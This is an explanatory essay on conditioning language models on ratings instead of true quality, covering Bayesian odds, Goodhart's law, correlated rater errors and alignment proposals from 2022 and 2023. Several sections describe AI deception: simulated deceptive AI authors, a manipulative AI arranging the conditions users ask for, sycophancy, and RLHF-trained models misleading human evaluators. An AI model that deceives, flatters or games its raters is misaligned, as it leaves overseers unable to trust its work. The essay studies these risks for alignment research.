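# Conditioning a Language Model on Approval Instead of True Quality

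## What it means to ask a model for highly rated text

A large language model can produce nearly every kind of text found in its training data, both good and bad, so anyone who wants excellent text needs a way to ask for it. One way is to describe how people received the text, such as a proof that referees accepted or a research plan that a panel of experts gave full marks. In probability, this is called conditioning, which means restricting the model's probabilities over all texts to the texts that fit a stated observation, here a high rating. But a text may be rated highly because it is good or because it merely looks good to the people rating it.

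The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend. Alignment researchers wanted help with problems they could not solve themselves, and these are also the problems where readers have the most trouble telling a good answer from a convincing one.

### Models, texts and conditions

Developers train a language model to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of the whole text, so the trained model defines a probability distribution over texts. The base distribution is this distribution before anyone conditions it on quality or approval, and it reflects the patterns in the training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model that had gone through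 only this first stage of training. The model completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then runs on, as web pages do, to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the weekday on which 2009 began.

A prompt is the simplest condition. If x is the prompt and y a possible continuation, then

P(y | x) = P(x followed by y) / P(x).

Conditioning on a prompt excludes every text that doesn't fit it. The division then rescales the probabilities of the remaining texts by the same factor, so their relative odds don't change. Suppose a prompt has only three possible continuations, and the three complete texts have base probabilities of six, three and one in a million. Given the prompt, the continuations have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent.

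A rating works the same way, except that it is seldom certain which texts would earn it. The rule is then to reweight each text by its chance of approval:

P(text | approved) is proportional to P(text) × P(approved | text).

Whether the text is any good appears nowhere in this formula. It matters only so far as it changes the chance that raters approve.

### The proposals of 2022

Two 2022 essays argued for conditioning a model to get research out of it. Jozdien (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, treats a generative model as a prior over possible worlds, meaning a set of probabilities assigned to them before any evidence comes in. A prompt states a property of the world, and the output is a sample from the worlds with that property, weighted by their prior probabilities. If the prompt announces an excerpt from the last public broadcast before an asteroid strikes, a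 strong enough model should produce a broadcast that fits how society would have changed by then, and even the point before impact at which communications would fail.

Jozdien concluded from this picture that conditions sort outcomes "based on likelihood, not optimality", which made the approach attractive for safety. In a well-known thought experiment, a system that maximizes the number of paperclips might turn everything within reach into paperclips. A generative model conditioned on somebody having a lot of paperclips instead describes a person who bought them at a shop. Jozdien hoped that, at the limit of capability, one could condition on a superhuman alignment researcher and read what that researcher wrote. The training data supposedly already contained the raw material for such a researcher, and the task was to extract it.

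The paperclip example is sound but limited, because conditioning favors the likeliest text that meets the condition, whether or not it is what the user had in mind. If the likeliest way for a research plan to get top marks is to be fluent and well formatted, conditioning exactly on top marks will mostly return fluent and well formatted plans. Jozdien warned of a version of this problem, in which a simpler world than the intended one might satisfy the condition.

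Jermyn (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models*, illustrates this problem with a character named Alice. The prompt introduces her as the world's best alignment researcher, and the text that follows scores well on a benchmark of alignment tasks. At least three different Alices fit that record. She could be able and helpful, an AI with other aims that is playing along, or an overconfident human who happened to do well on this benchmark. To make the overconfident Alice less probable, Jermyn first added to the prompt that she had proved 132 theorems, which the prompt would list in full, and then that she had solved 47 open problems, with three machine proof checkers and seven well-regarded researchers confirming every solution.

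In the second version, the user asks for more than any human has done, but this version has a new weakness. The user no longer sees the proofs, only a report that others checked them, and in some of the worlds that fit the report, Alice has manipulated the checkers. Jermyn's remedy was to ask Alice for the proofs and run them through one's own checker.

Another proposal in the same essay removes Alice. The prompt describes a world that stopped research on machine learning capabilities in the year 2000, spent two percent of its output on alignment for two thousand years, and then produced a textbook that machines and independent readers verified over another century. The model's task is to print the textbook. Jermyn acknowledged that all of this depends on the model staying accurate under any condition it is given, and a condition this remote tests that assumption severely.

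A commenter on Jozdien's post made the more basic objection that typing "Alice is a brilliant researcher" adds those words to the prompt without making them true in whatever picture of the world the model contains. The commenter also asked whether prompts that look equally reasonable would yield similar or radically different advice, and pointed out that the answer depends partly on what the reader would accept as good advice.

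### Conditioning on the record

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) made the doubt precise in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They compare a language model to a program that predicts what a set of cameras will show. The language model's "camera" is the whole procedure that turns events into training data: somebody writes a text, a site publishes it, a program collects the page, and a filter keeps or discards it. One can condition such a model only on what the camera could record, not on the underlying fact. They call this kind of condition an observation conditional.

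The standard illustration comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organization. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives a version in which several cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a machine-learning system predicts very well what the cameras will show over the next hour. If the owner asks for a future in which the cameras keep showing a diamond, the diamond may still be there, or a thief may have taken it and either put a screen with its picture in front of the lens or left a fake in its place. The predicted images are identical in all these cases, so no condition on the images can separate them. The owner wants to condition on the diamond being in the vault, but the model has no input for that.

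ARC calls the missing step eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. The predictor may well represent the theft internally, since predicting the cameras' images requires tracking what happens around them. The problem is to train a system that reports such hidden facts honestly. Researchers are still working on it. Friedl (2026) and four co-authors define the problem formally with causal influence diagrams, which show how variables in an environment and an agent's decisions affect one another. Hubinger and colleagues asked instead how much one could safely do without solving it.

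An observation still carries information about what caused it. If someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very probably there yesterday, and a good predictive model conditioned on the find will predict that it was. This helps less when the observation has many other plausible explanations. Hubinger and colleagues tried conditioning GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The continuation began with a statement that, regrettably, no single solution exists, which most documents with that title would have had to admit. When they changed the heading to present the document as an ARC technical report, the continuation began with a promise to set out a full solution. The new heading had produced a document that claimed to solve the problem, but they could not tell whether it was also the model's best attempt at solving it.

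They also point out that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could be the title of an April Fools' post as well as a serious book. Their remedy is to add more observations: the book is still online on several days other than the first of April, other experts have published detailed analyses of it, and named researchers have cryptographically signed their agreement. Each addition makes a joke or a forgery less likely, but does little to rule out a flawed text that has sincerely convinced the people who signed.

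True quality is the property the user wants, such as a proof being correct or a plan being sound. Approval is the raters' observed judgement, which depends on true quality but also on how the text looks to them. A persuasive fake, the main worry here, is a text that lacks true quality but that raters approve of about as readily as good work. It need not be intended to deceive, since an honest mathematician who misses a subtle gap in an argument can write one. The share of approved texts that are fakes depends on how common good work was to begin with and on how well the raters judge.

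### Three judges

In a December 2022 forum discussion, one participant distinguished three kinds of "approval" that people tend to confuse. The first is a learned score from a model trained to imitate human ratings. The second is the thumbs up or thumbs down of a rater who reads the answer. The third is hypothetical: the judgment a whole research group would reach if it could deliberate about this one answer with unlimited time and every assistance. Only the third comes close to true quality. The other two are proxies, or measurable stand-ins for what the user wants.

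Errors can enter at either step. When a learned score diverges from the rater's judgment, the results are often obvious. Lambert says a model pushed too far towards such a score may produce repeated text, sudden changes of language and too many special characters, none of which a person would knowingly reward. When the rater's judgment differs from what the research group wants, the error is harder to notice because the rater likes the output. Lambert's example is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o took this to an extreme. When a user claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet", the model responded with admiration. Lambert attributes such behaviour partly to preference data that gives too much weight to sounding supportive or confident and too little to being accurate.

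Most of the careful measurement concerns the first step. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) used one model as the learned score, called the proxy, and a second, fixed model in place of the human, called the gold standard. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used the same design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. Where data was the limiting factor, the improvement in gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so more data brings the learned score closer to the rater, but slowly. The gold model is correct by definition, so these experiments leave out cases where the rater is wrong, such as when a persuasive fake earns a high rating.

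### Four ways for a proxy to fail

This kind of problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. In current use, the law is that a proxy tends to stop tracking its goal once people select or optimize for the proxy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens.

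In regressional Goodhart, the mildest form of Goodhart's law, selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. If each essay's score is its quality plus some luck, the winner of a large competition was probably both good and lucky, and a second panel will tend to give it a lower score.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases so unusual that the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in winds beyond its design limits, so a rule that predicts damage from its readings fails in the worst storms.

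In causal Goodhart, someone acts to raise the measure in a way that breaks its link with the goal. For example, a teacher can raise students' grades by altering the records, but the students learn nothing from it.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. According to a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras to collect it.

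The regressional and extremal forms of Goodhart's law require only selection. In Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model, a regulator permits every state whose measured score reaches some threshold, which is the same operation as keeping the texts that raters approve. The causal form requires an intervention, but conditioning can still involve a causal mistake. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a measure with an additional cause that the regulator has ignored, and approval is such a measure because both quality and persuasiveness raise it. With selection alone, ignoring the additional cause makes the regressional or extremal error worse.

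### Ways of using a rating

Several procedures use ratings to improve a model's output, and they differ in how far they depart from the base distribution. Filtering draws many samples and keeps those that pass a test. With a fixed test and enough samples, it carries out conditioning exactly. Best-of-n draws n samples, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. Lambert stresses that it leaves the model unchanged; all the extra computation happens when the user asks the question.

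A quantilizer ranks the options in a base distribution by a score and returns a random draw from the top fraction q. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in 2015 as a safer substitute for a system that always takes the highest-scoring option. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer that draws from the top tenth has an expected cost at most ten times that of drawing from the base distribution, so the guarantee is weak if the base distribution's own expected cost is high. Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) suggests building one by sampling repeatedly from a suitably conditioned language model and returning the best result, but finds little to gain because whatever makes the quantilizer more powerful than the plain model also makes it more dangerous.

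Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes a language model's weights so that its answers earn higher scores from a reward model. In the standard recipe, this is the last step, after developers have taught the language model to follow instructions and trained the reward model on human preferences between pairs of answers. Lambert describes RLHF as now one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a program can verify. RLHF still matters most for tasks where nobody can write such a program, which are also the tasks where one would want to condition on expert approval.

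Researchers compare these procedures by how far each one moves the distribution, usually measured by the KL divergence. To calculate it, they draw texts from the new distribution, take the natural logarithm of the factor by which each has become more probable, and average the results. The average, in units called nats, is zero if nothing has changed. If a filter keeps a tenth of the base distribution, every surviving text becomes ten times as probable and the divergence is about 2.3 nats. If it keeps a thousandth, the divergence is about 6.9 nats. RLHF commonly moves the distribution much farther than best-of-n does, and developers usually add a penalty on the KL divergence to limit the change. The penalty makes the two approaches harder to distinguish, and Hubinger and colleagues count reinforcement learning with such a penalty as another way of imposing a condition.

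The hope is that conditioning on approval will preserve what is sensible in the base distribution. In the writing people actually produce, sound work tends to win approval more often than unsound work, and because conditioning preserves relative odds, bizarre ways of pleasing a rater should stay as rare compared with ordinary ways as they were before. But conditioning also preserves the odds of persuasive, unsound work, including work written in good faith, and a condition that only one text in a million can meet selects strongly. Does conditioning on approval fail more mildly than explicitly optimizing the same signal, or do the two fail in the same way?

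## Working out what share of approved texts are good

If a model conditions perfectly on approval, the share of its outputs that are good follows from how common good work and fakes are in the base distribution and how often raters approve each.

### The odds after approval

After conditioning, the chance of drawing a text from some group is proportional to the group's base probability times its approval rate. Dividing this product for good texts by the same product for persuasive fakes gives

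P(good | approved) / P(fake | approved) = [P(good) / P(fake)] × [P(approved | good) / P(approved | fake)].

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds of good work to persuasive fakes among approved texts. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which depend only on the base distribution. The second is the ratio of the two groups' approval rates, which is close to one because raters approve persuasive fakes about as readily as good work. Approval therefore hardly changes the odds and mainly removes ordinary texts, which are neither good nor convincing.

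Some invented numbers give a sense of scale. Let one text in 1,000 be excellent, one in 10,000 a persuasive fake, and the rest ordinary. Raters approve 90 percent of the excellent texts, 90 percent of the fakes and 1 percent of the ordinary ones, a lower error rate than one should assume of real raters without measuring it. A million draws from the base distribution then thin out like this:

| Texts remaining | Excellent | Persuasive fakes | Ordinary |
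|---|---|---|---|
| Before any rating | 1,000 | 100 | 998,900 |
| After one approval | 900 | 90 | 9,989 |
| After two independent approvals | 810 | 81 | 100 |
| After three independent approvals | 729 | 73 | 1 |

After one approval, about 8 percent of the remaining texts are excellent, 1 percent are fakes and 91 percent are ordinary. Raters reject 99 percent of ordinary texts, but the base distribution contains so many that they still make up most of what passes. After three approvals, about 91 percent are excellent, up from one in 1,000 in the base distribution, while 9 percent are fakes and 0.1 percent are ordinary. A fourth rater would add almost nothing, because there are ten excellent texts for each fake however many raters approve, so the excellent share can't rise above ten in eleven.

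How the raters are combined also matters. If the user accepts any text that at least one of ten raters likes, nearly 10 percent of ordinary texts are accepted. Only about 1 percent of the accepted texts are then excellent, which is worse than with a single rater.

The same arithmetic is familiar from a long argument about medical research. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, applied it to scientific claims, with a test of statistical significance in place of the rater. Let R be the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those a field tests, 1 − β the chance that a study detects a true one, and α the chance that it reports a false one. The share of reported findings that are true is then

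(1 − β)R / [(1 − β)R + α].

Ioannidis imagines a study that tests 100,000 gene variants, about ten of which are linked to schizophrenia. If the study has a 60 percent chance of detecting a real link and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm for each variant without one, a link it reports has only a 0.12 percent chance of being real, up from 0.01 percent before the study.

The essay then adds bias, u, the fraction of results that should have been negative but that researchers report as positive through selective reporting or flexible analysis. Replying to two critics, Ioannidis (2007) calculated that if chance errors shrink to zero but bias remains, the share of true findings can reach at most 1 − u/(R + u). Persuasive fakes correspond to u. In the example above, R is about 0.001 and u is about 0.0001, which gives the same ceiling of 91 percent. The ceiling is above one half only if u is smaller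 than R, so a user can expect mostly good work only if fakes are rarer than good work.

Repetition helps when errors are due to chance. In *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) calculated the effect of replication, assuming no bias. If there is one true hypothesis for every ten false ones, and each study detects only 20 percent of true effects, three or more positive results in ten studies raise the share of true findings to 74 percent. If there is one true hypothesis for every 10,000 false ones, the same results raise it to only 0.3 percent. Even fully independent approvals can't make up for very low prior odds unless there are many of them.

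### When raters make the same mistake

The drop from 9,989 ordinary texts to one depends on each rater's mistakes being unrelated to the others'. Condorcet's jury theorem makes the same assumption about voters. If each juror is more likely than not to be right, and the votes are independent once the truth is fixed, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, objected that real jurors sit through the same trial instead of each having their own view of the crime. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, the hair may mislead all of them at once. Similarly, an observer who knows that the defendant is guilty and sees ten jurors vote for acquittal should expect the eleventh to do the same. Dietrich and List therefore assume that votes are independent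 only once the evidence is fixed. In their model, enlarging the jury removes mistakes in reading the evidence, and the chance of a correct verdict approaches the chance that the evidence wasn't misleading. Depending on how much certainty a court requires, even a unanimous jury may be unable to establish guilt, however large it is.

The evidence that raters share is the text itself. Suppose a thousandth of the ordinary texts contain a mistake that all the raters tend to miss, so that each rater approves 90 percent of these texts. Raters are slightly stricter with the other ordinary texts, which keeps the overall approval rate for ordinary texts at 1 percent. After one approval, the excellent share is still 8 percent. After three, about 730 of the texts with the shared mistake remain, along with the 729 excellent ones, and the excellent share is 48 percent instead of 91. The texts with the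 shared mistake are by definition persuasive fakes. The number of fakes therefore depends on the panel as well as on the texts, and it can't be worked out from a single rater's error rate.

Human experts can make the same mistakes without talking to each other. In lecture slides on the jury theorem, Dietrich gives the example of economic advisers in 2007, who had learned the same theories and looked at the same apparently safe bank balance sheets.

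Among language models that act as raters, researchers have measured the overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, set up ten judges, using five small open-weight models with two prompts each, and had them pick the better of two responses. The errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.21. To express this as an effective number of judges, they use

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

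where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation. The ten judges provided about as much independent information as 3.5. Three much more accurate judges from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had an error correlation of 0.56 and made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. Their effective number was 1.4. This number doesn't predict how often a majority vote is right, and the three did very well as a panel. But when they are wrong, their agreement is poor evidence that they are right.

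Using judges from different companies helped little, because pairs of frontier models from different providers shared about as many errors as pairs from the same provider. Combining strong and weak models helped more. The errors of a frontier model and a small open-weight one had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five small models to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. Hossain and colleagues couldn't say why the strongest models fail on the same items. Differences in difficulty, as measured by the weaker judges, did not explain it.

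Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had already seen the trend in 71 models answering multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third expected by chance, and more accurate pairs agreed more often. When some of the models graded the rest, the graders gave too much credit to models weaker than themselves, because a grader marks a wrong answer as correct whenever its own answer is the same. If one model writes and another approves, the writer's mistakes will therefore tend to be ones the approver would also have made.

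Looking for contradictions is a partial remedy. If a model asserts both a claim and its negation, one of them must be wrong, so we can detect the error without knowing which is true. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that this check cannot detect an internally consistent error that models share.

### Where the fakes come from

Many persuasive fakes are honest mistakes. In 1847, as Nautilus recounts, Augustin Louis Cauchy and Gabriel Lamé, two of the best mathematicians of their time, each believed that he had proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Both had tacitly assumed that the complex numbers in their arguments factor into primes in only one way, as ordinary numbers do, which is false in general. According to the University of St Andrews' *27th June*, people submitted thousands of attempts between 1908, when the Göttingen Academy announced a prize for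 a proof, and 1997, when Andrew Wiles collected it. Most of these would not have fooled an expert, but a model trained on mathematical writing has learned from the failed proofs too.

AI systems now add their own honest mistakes. In October 2026, OpenAI released nearly 400 AI-generated mathematical results in more than 700 manuscripts, and within days three papers were taken down because of a sign error, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Verge. Three is a small number for a release of that size, but a sign error is the kind of mistake that leaves a proof looking correct.

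Other fakes come from authors who write to impress. Readers have long taken difficult, polished prose as a sign of careful work, which was somewhat reasonable when polish took effort. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints from 2018 to mid-2024 and used word frequencies to estimate which ones were written with a language model's help. Papers with longer sentences and words were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed venue if they were written without such help, but less likely if they were written with it. Referees' scores for more than 7,000 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal.

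Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex machine-written prose often hides weak research. However, they measure quality by whether referees and editors approved a paper. Their data show that complex prose no longer goes with approval as it once did, and that referees rejected many of the complex machine-written papers. The data can't show how many weak papers the referees accepted.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 2.5 million full papers published between 2015 and 2025. About a thousand words changed in frequency after 2022, but most trends in vocabulary, structure and topic continued, and the density of scientific terms kept rising. This is good evidence against a collapse in how papers are written. It is weak evidence about fakes, because a persuasive fake would also have a rich vocabulary, plenty of technical terms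 and the usual sections in the usual order.

A more speculative source is an AI that poses as an expert. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn considers asking a model for the work of a very capable biologist, sampling many times and keeping the best result. With mild selection, the model plays a biologist who might plausibly exist. With harder selection, the high-scoring text may come from the model playing a better biologist, the same biologist on the best day of their life, or a deceptive AI pretending to be an extremely capable and well-meaning human biologist.

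Hubinger and colleagues argue that a good predictor should always give some probability to a deceptive AI having written a text, even if the training data contains no such AI, just as people can imagine one without having met it. They also found that GPT-3.5 attributed some of its own text to machines. When they prompted it to name the author of an article it had produced on the future of AI, it answered "an AI writer". Fine-tuning may have encouraged that answer, and nothing in it suggests that the AI writer was deceptive. Nobody has measured how much probability current models give to deceptive AI authors. For requests that people could ordinarily fulfil themselves, honest mistakes and showy writing seem likely to be far more common than deception by an AI.

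A model can return fakes without aiming to deceive, because the posterior odds depend only on base probabilities and approval rates, not on the model's intentions. In the example, about one in eleven texts with three approvals is a fake, so a predictor with perfect probabilities and no goals returns a fake that often. A model that withheld the fakes would predict approved texts incorrectly, and further training on prediction would push it to include them again. When the simulated author is a deceptive AI, the deception belongs to the character. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to a human researcher who tries their best to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write. Following the resulting advice would be unwise even if the researcher meant no harm.

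### Asking for more

In the first example there were ten excellent texts for every fake. Suppose instead that the user wants something far beyond what people normally write, such as a full solution to a famous open problem. If a real solution has a base probability of one in a billion and a convincing imitation has one of one in a million, with the same approval rates as before, the odds are 1,000 to one in favor of an imitation. Once enough raters have removed the ordinary texts, about 0.1 percent of approved texts are good.

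Removing the ordinary texts takes more approvals than before. After three independent approvals, they are still more than half of the total, and the good share is 0.04 percent. A fourth approval raises the good share to about 0.1 percent, and further approvals leave it there.

Between the two examples, good texts became a million times rarer, while texts that only look good became a hundred times rarer. Harder requests often have this effect. To solve an open problem, an author has to get every step right, including steps that nobody has managed before. To imitate a solution, the author needs only the features that raters check, which are fluent prose, correct notation, a plausible strategy, and no error that a reader is likely to catch in the time available. These features change much less from an easy problem to a hard one. A harder problem may even make imitation easier, since fewer people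 can follow the argument.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with chess. In 1990, the most likely source of an exceptionally strong game was an exceptional human player, but by 2022 it was almost certainly a computer. They expect the most likely explanation to shift in the same way whenever someone conditions on work beyond what humans would produce by default.

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* applies the odds formula to a manipulative AI. One condition it considers is that a solution to the alignment problem has been published and three named researchers approve of it with high confidence. Suppose this has probability x if no AI is manipulating the world. A powerful AI that wanted to influence the readers of the model's output, and could foresee what they would condition on, would make the condition hold with probability near one. Conditioning therefore multiplies the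 odds of manipulation by about 1/x. If the prior odds of such an AI are one in a billion, they rise to one in a thousand when x is one in a million, and to even odds when x is one in a billion.

This calculation uses the model's probabilities, which the user may not know. Hubinger and colleagues discuss conditioning on a nuclear war that slows AI development, so that any research in the predicted future is more likely to be done by humans. If the model assigns such a war a much lower probability than the user does, the condition could make manipulation more probable instead of less. Adding observations to exclude jokes and parodies carries a similar risk, because each ordinary explanation excluded leaves a larger share of the probability to both the real solution and the manipulated one.

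A commenter on *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* questioned the assumption that the AI can foresee the condition. If the AI has to guess and is right with probability p, the odds of manipulation change by a factor of p/x instead of 1/x, where x is the condition's natural probability. That factor may be less than one. The user could then lower p by choosing at random among several conditions that would serve equally well. A reply gave a counterexample with four mutually exclusive events, each with a natural probability of one in eight. If the user conditions on one at random, the AI has a one-in-four chance of having arranged the right event, so the odds of manipulation double. They also double if the user conditions on any one of the four happening, which has a natural probability of one half. Random choice therefore gains nothing here over asking for something less specific.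 Neither side claimed to have proved that this always holds. The exchange concerns only deliberate fakes, because a sincere mistake doesn't depend on anyone guessing what the user will ask.

Faking a good answer has no advantage when it is as hard as producing one. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes, and nobody has published its factors. Hubinger and colleagues mention it as a case where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. Any two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to RSA-2048 are a factorization of it, so if a rater multiplies correctly, every text they approve is good, however improbable a correct answer is. A user who filters for approved texts may never get one.

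Proofs that a computer checks come close to this. A fake could pass only by exploiting a fault in the checker or by proving a different statement from the one the user wanted. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues wrote that almost none of the outputs people might want from a powerful AI could be formally verified with known methods. Mathematics has since become a partial exception. Signal Desk notes that OpenAI said 300 of the main results in its October release had versions in the proof assistant Lean. Research plans usually have no such test, and it is much easier to write a plan that looks sound than one that is sound.

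### How selection sets quality against persuasiveness

Conditioning on approval also changes how quality and persuasiveness relate to each other. Suppose the two are unrelated in the base distribution, with 10 percent of texts good and 10 percent persuasive, and suppose that raters approve 90 percent of texts that have at least one of these traits and 1 percent of those with neither. Out of 10,000 texts:

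| Texts | Persuasive | Plain | Share that are persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All texts: good | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| All texts: not good | 900 | 8,100 | 10% |
| Approved texts: good | 90 | 810 | 10% |
| Approved texts: not good | 810 | 81 | 91% |

Before selection, a text's persuasiveness was independent of its quality. Among approved texts, the correlation between the two traits is about −0.8. A bad text rarely passes unless it is persuasive, so nearly all the bad texts that get approved are persuasive.

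Statisticians call a variable with two causes a collider, and Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017), in *Collider scope*, explain how selecting on one distorts the results of large medical studies. *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* gives the example of a university that admits applicants who are good at academic work, sport, or both. The two abilities are negatively correlated among its students, even if they are unrelated among applicants. McElreath applies the idea to science in a textbook chapter. If grant panels and journals select studies for both newsworthiness and trustworthiness, that alone is enough to make the more newsworthy of the selected studies less trustworthy. The reversal Kusumegi and colleagues found has another cause, since they looked at all preprints, not only accepted ones.

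The size and even the direction of the effect depend on how raters combine the two traits. Let the odds ratio be the odds that a good text is persuasive divided by the odds that a bad text is. Selection multiplies it by

(a × d) / (b × c),

where a is the approval rate for texts with both traits, d for texts with neither, and b and c for texts with only one of them. In the table the factor is 0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.9), or 1/90. If raters instead approved 90 percent of texts with both traits, 10 percent of those with one and 5 percent of those with neither, the factor would be 4.5, and approved texts would show a positive correlation. The base distribution may also start with a positive one, if good researchers tend to write well, and selection then has to overcome it.

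With raters like those in the table, though, a user who picks a persuasive approved text has a 10 percent chance of getting good work, compared with 91 percent for a user who picks a plain one.

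## Measuring how often raters approve bad work

The odds calculation requires knowing how often the user's own raters approve good work and how often they approve bad work that looks good. The second rate is harder to measure because someone has to know that a text is bad when the raters do not. To do this, experimenters use questions with known answers, pay experts to read carefully, or make good texts worse on purpose.

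The source of the bad texts matters too. Conditioning reweights texts the model might have written anyway, so a user needs approval rates for ordinary or selected samples. A model trained on approval writes different texts, and its mistakes may fool raters more often than the base model's.

### Two early experiments

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge answers from small language models before and after RLHF. In the reading task, 35 freelancers hired through Upwork had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage was right. They saw the model's argument for its choice and the passage. The passage was about 5,000 tokens, far too long to read in that time. The correct answers came from three to five people who worked without a time limit. In the programming task, ten engineering and computer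 science students had ten minutes per program and could run it on test cases they wrote themselves. A program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's own tests, 34 on average.

After RLHF, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent in one version of the reading task and from 46.7 to 70.2 percent in another. The share of wrong programs they approved rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless.

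Only the "before" figures apply directly to conditioning, because they describe ordinary samples from a model that had learned to imitate human answers. They also allow a rough estimate of how often evaluators approve right answers. In the second version of the reading task, about 52 percent of the first model's answers were right, and evaluators misjudged 40.8 percent of all its answers. Since they approved 47 percent of the wrong answers, they must have approved roughly 65 percent of the right ones. Approval from one of these evaluators therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only about 1.4.

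*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR Blogposts article by Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll, disputes the "after" figures and traces much of the effect to faults in the training code. During training, the model received so little of each passage that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model never received the passage. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly or be rewarded for doing so, which left persuasion as the main thing to learn. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

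Fluri, Chandna and Carroll then repeated the training for one version of the reading task with a newer model, full passages and other small repairs. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent instead of staying flat. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, though the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. They did not repeat the human part of the study, so we don't know how often people would approve the repaired model's mistakes. They accept that training on approval can teach a model to mislead, and doubt only that the original experiment shows how much this happens in practice.

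This criticism applies less to the "before" figures, since the faulty RLHF stage came later, but they probably overstate how well evaluators can spot bad work. Wen and colleagues describe the first model's arguments as often inconsistent. One began by defending answer A and ended by defending B. A stronger model would make fewer such mistakes, and the rest would be harder to spot.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested people on much more convincing false answers. They collected 266 common misconceptions and asked a model to agree with each one convincingly. For each misconception, they sampled 4,096 responses and kept the one that a preference model (another name for a reward model) scored highest. Five crowd-workers then compared it with a response that corrected the misconception and explained why it was wrong. The workers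 could not use the internet or any fact-checking tool. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

These fakes came from an instruction to mislead followed by very strict selection, so they show how well raters cope with strong fakes, not how often a model produces them. The comparison also helped the raters, because seeing the correction beside the falsehood gave them a cue to doubt it. Someone approving a single research plan has no such cue.

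The preference model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, did little better. It ranked the misleading response above a bare correction 95 percent of the time, and above a correction with an explanation for 45 percent of the hardest misconceptions. When it chose the best of 4,096 responses from the model told to agree, about 75 percent of its choices for the hardest misconceptions were still misleading. A scorer that always ranked truthful responses higher would have chosen misleading ones about 25 percent of the time, so a truthful response was available in most of the cases where the preference model chose a misleading one.

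Sharma and colleagues found that, in 15,000 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset, matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reexamined that dataset and two others, and separated warranted agreement from unwarranted. It used an automated grader to judge what was warranted, which matched human labels about 92 percent of the time. The preferred response was more agreeable than its rival somewhat more often than it was less agreeable. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in votes from users of the public site Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets.

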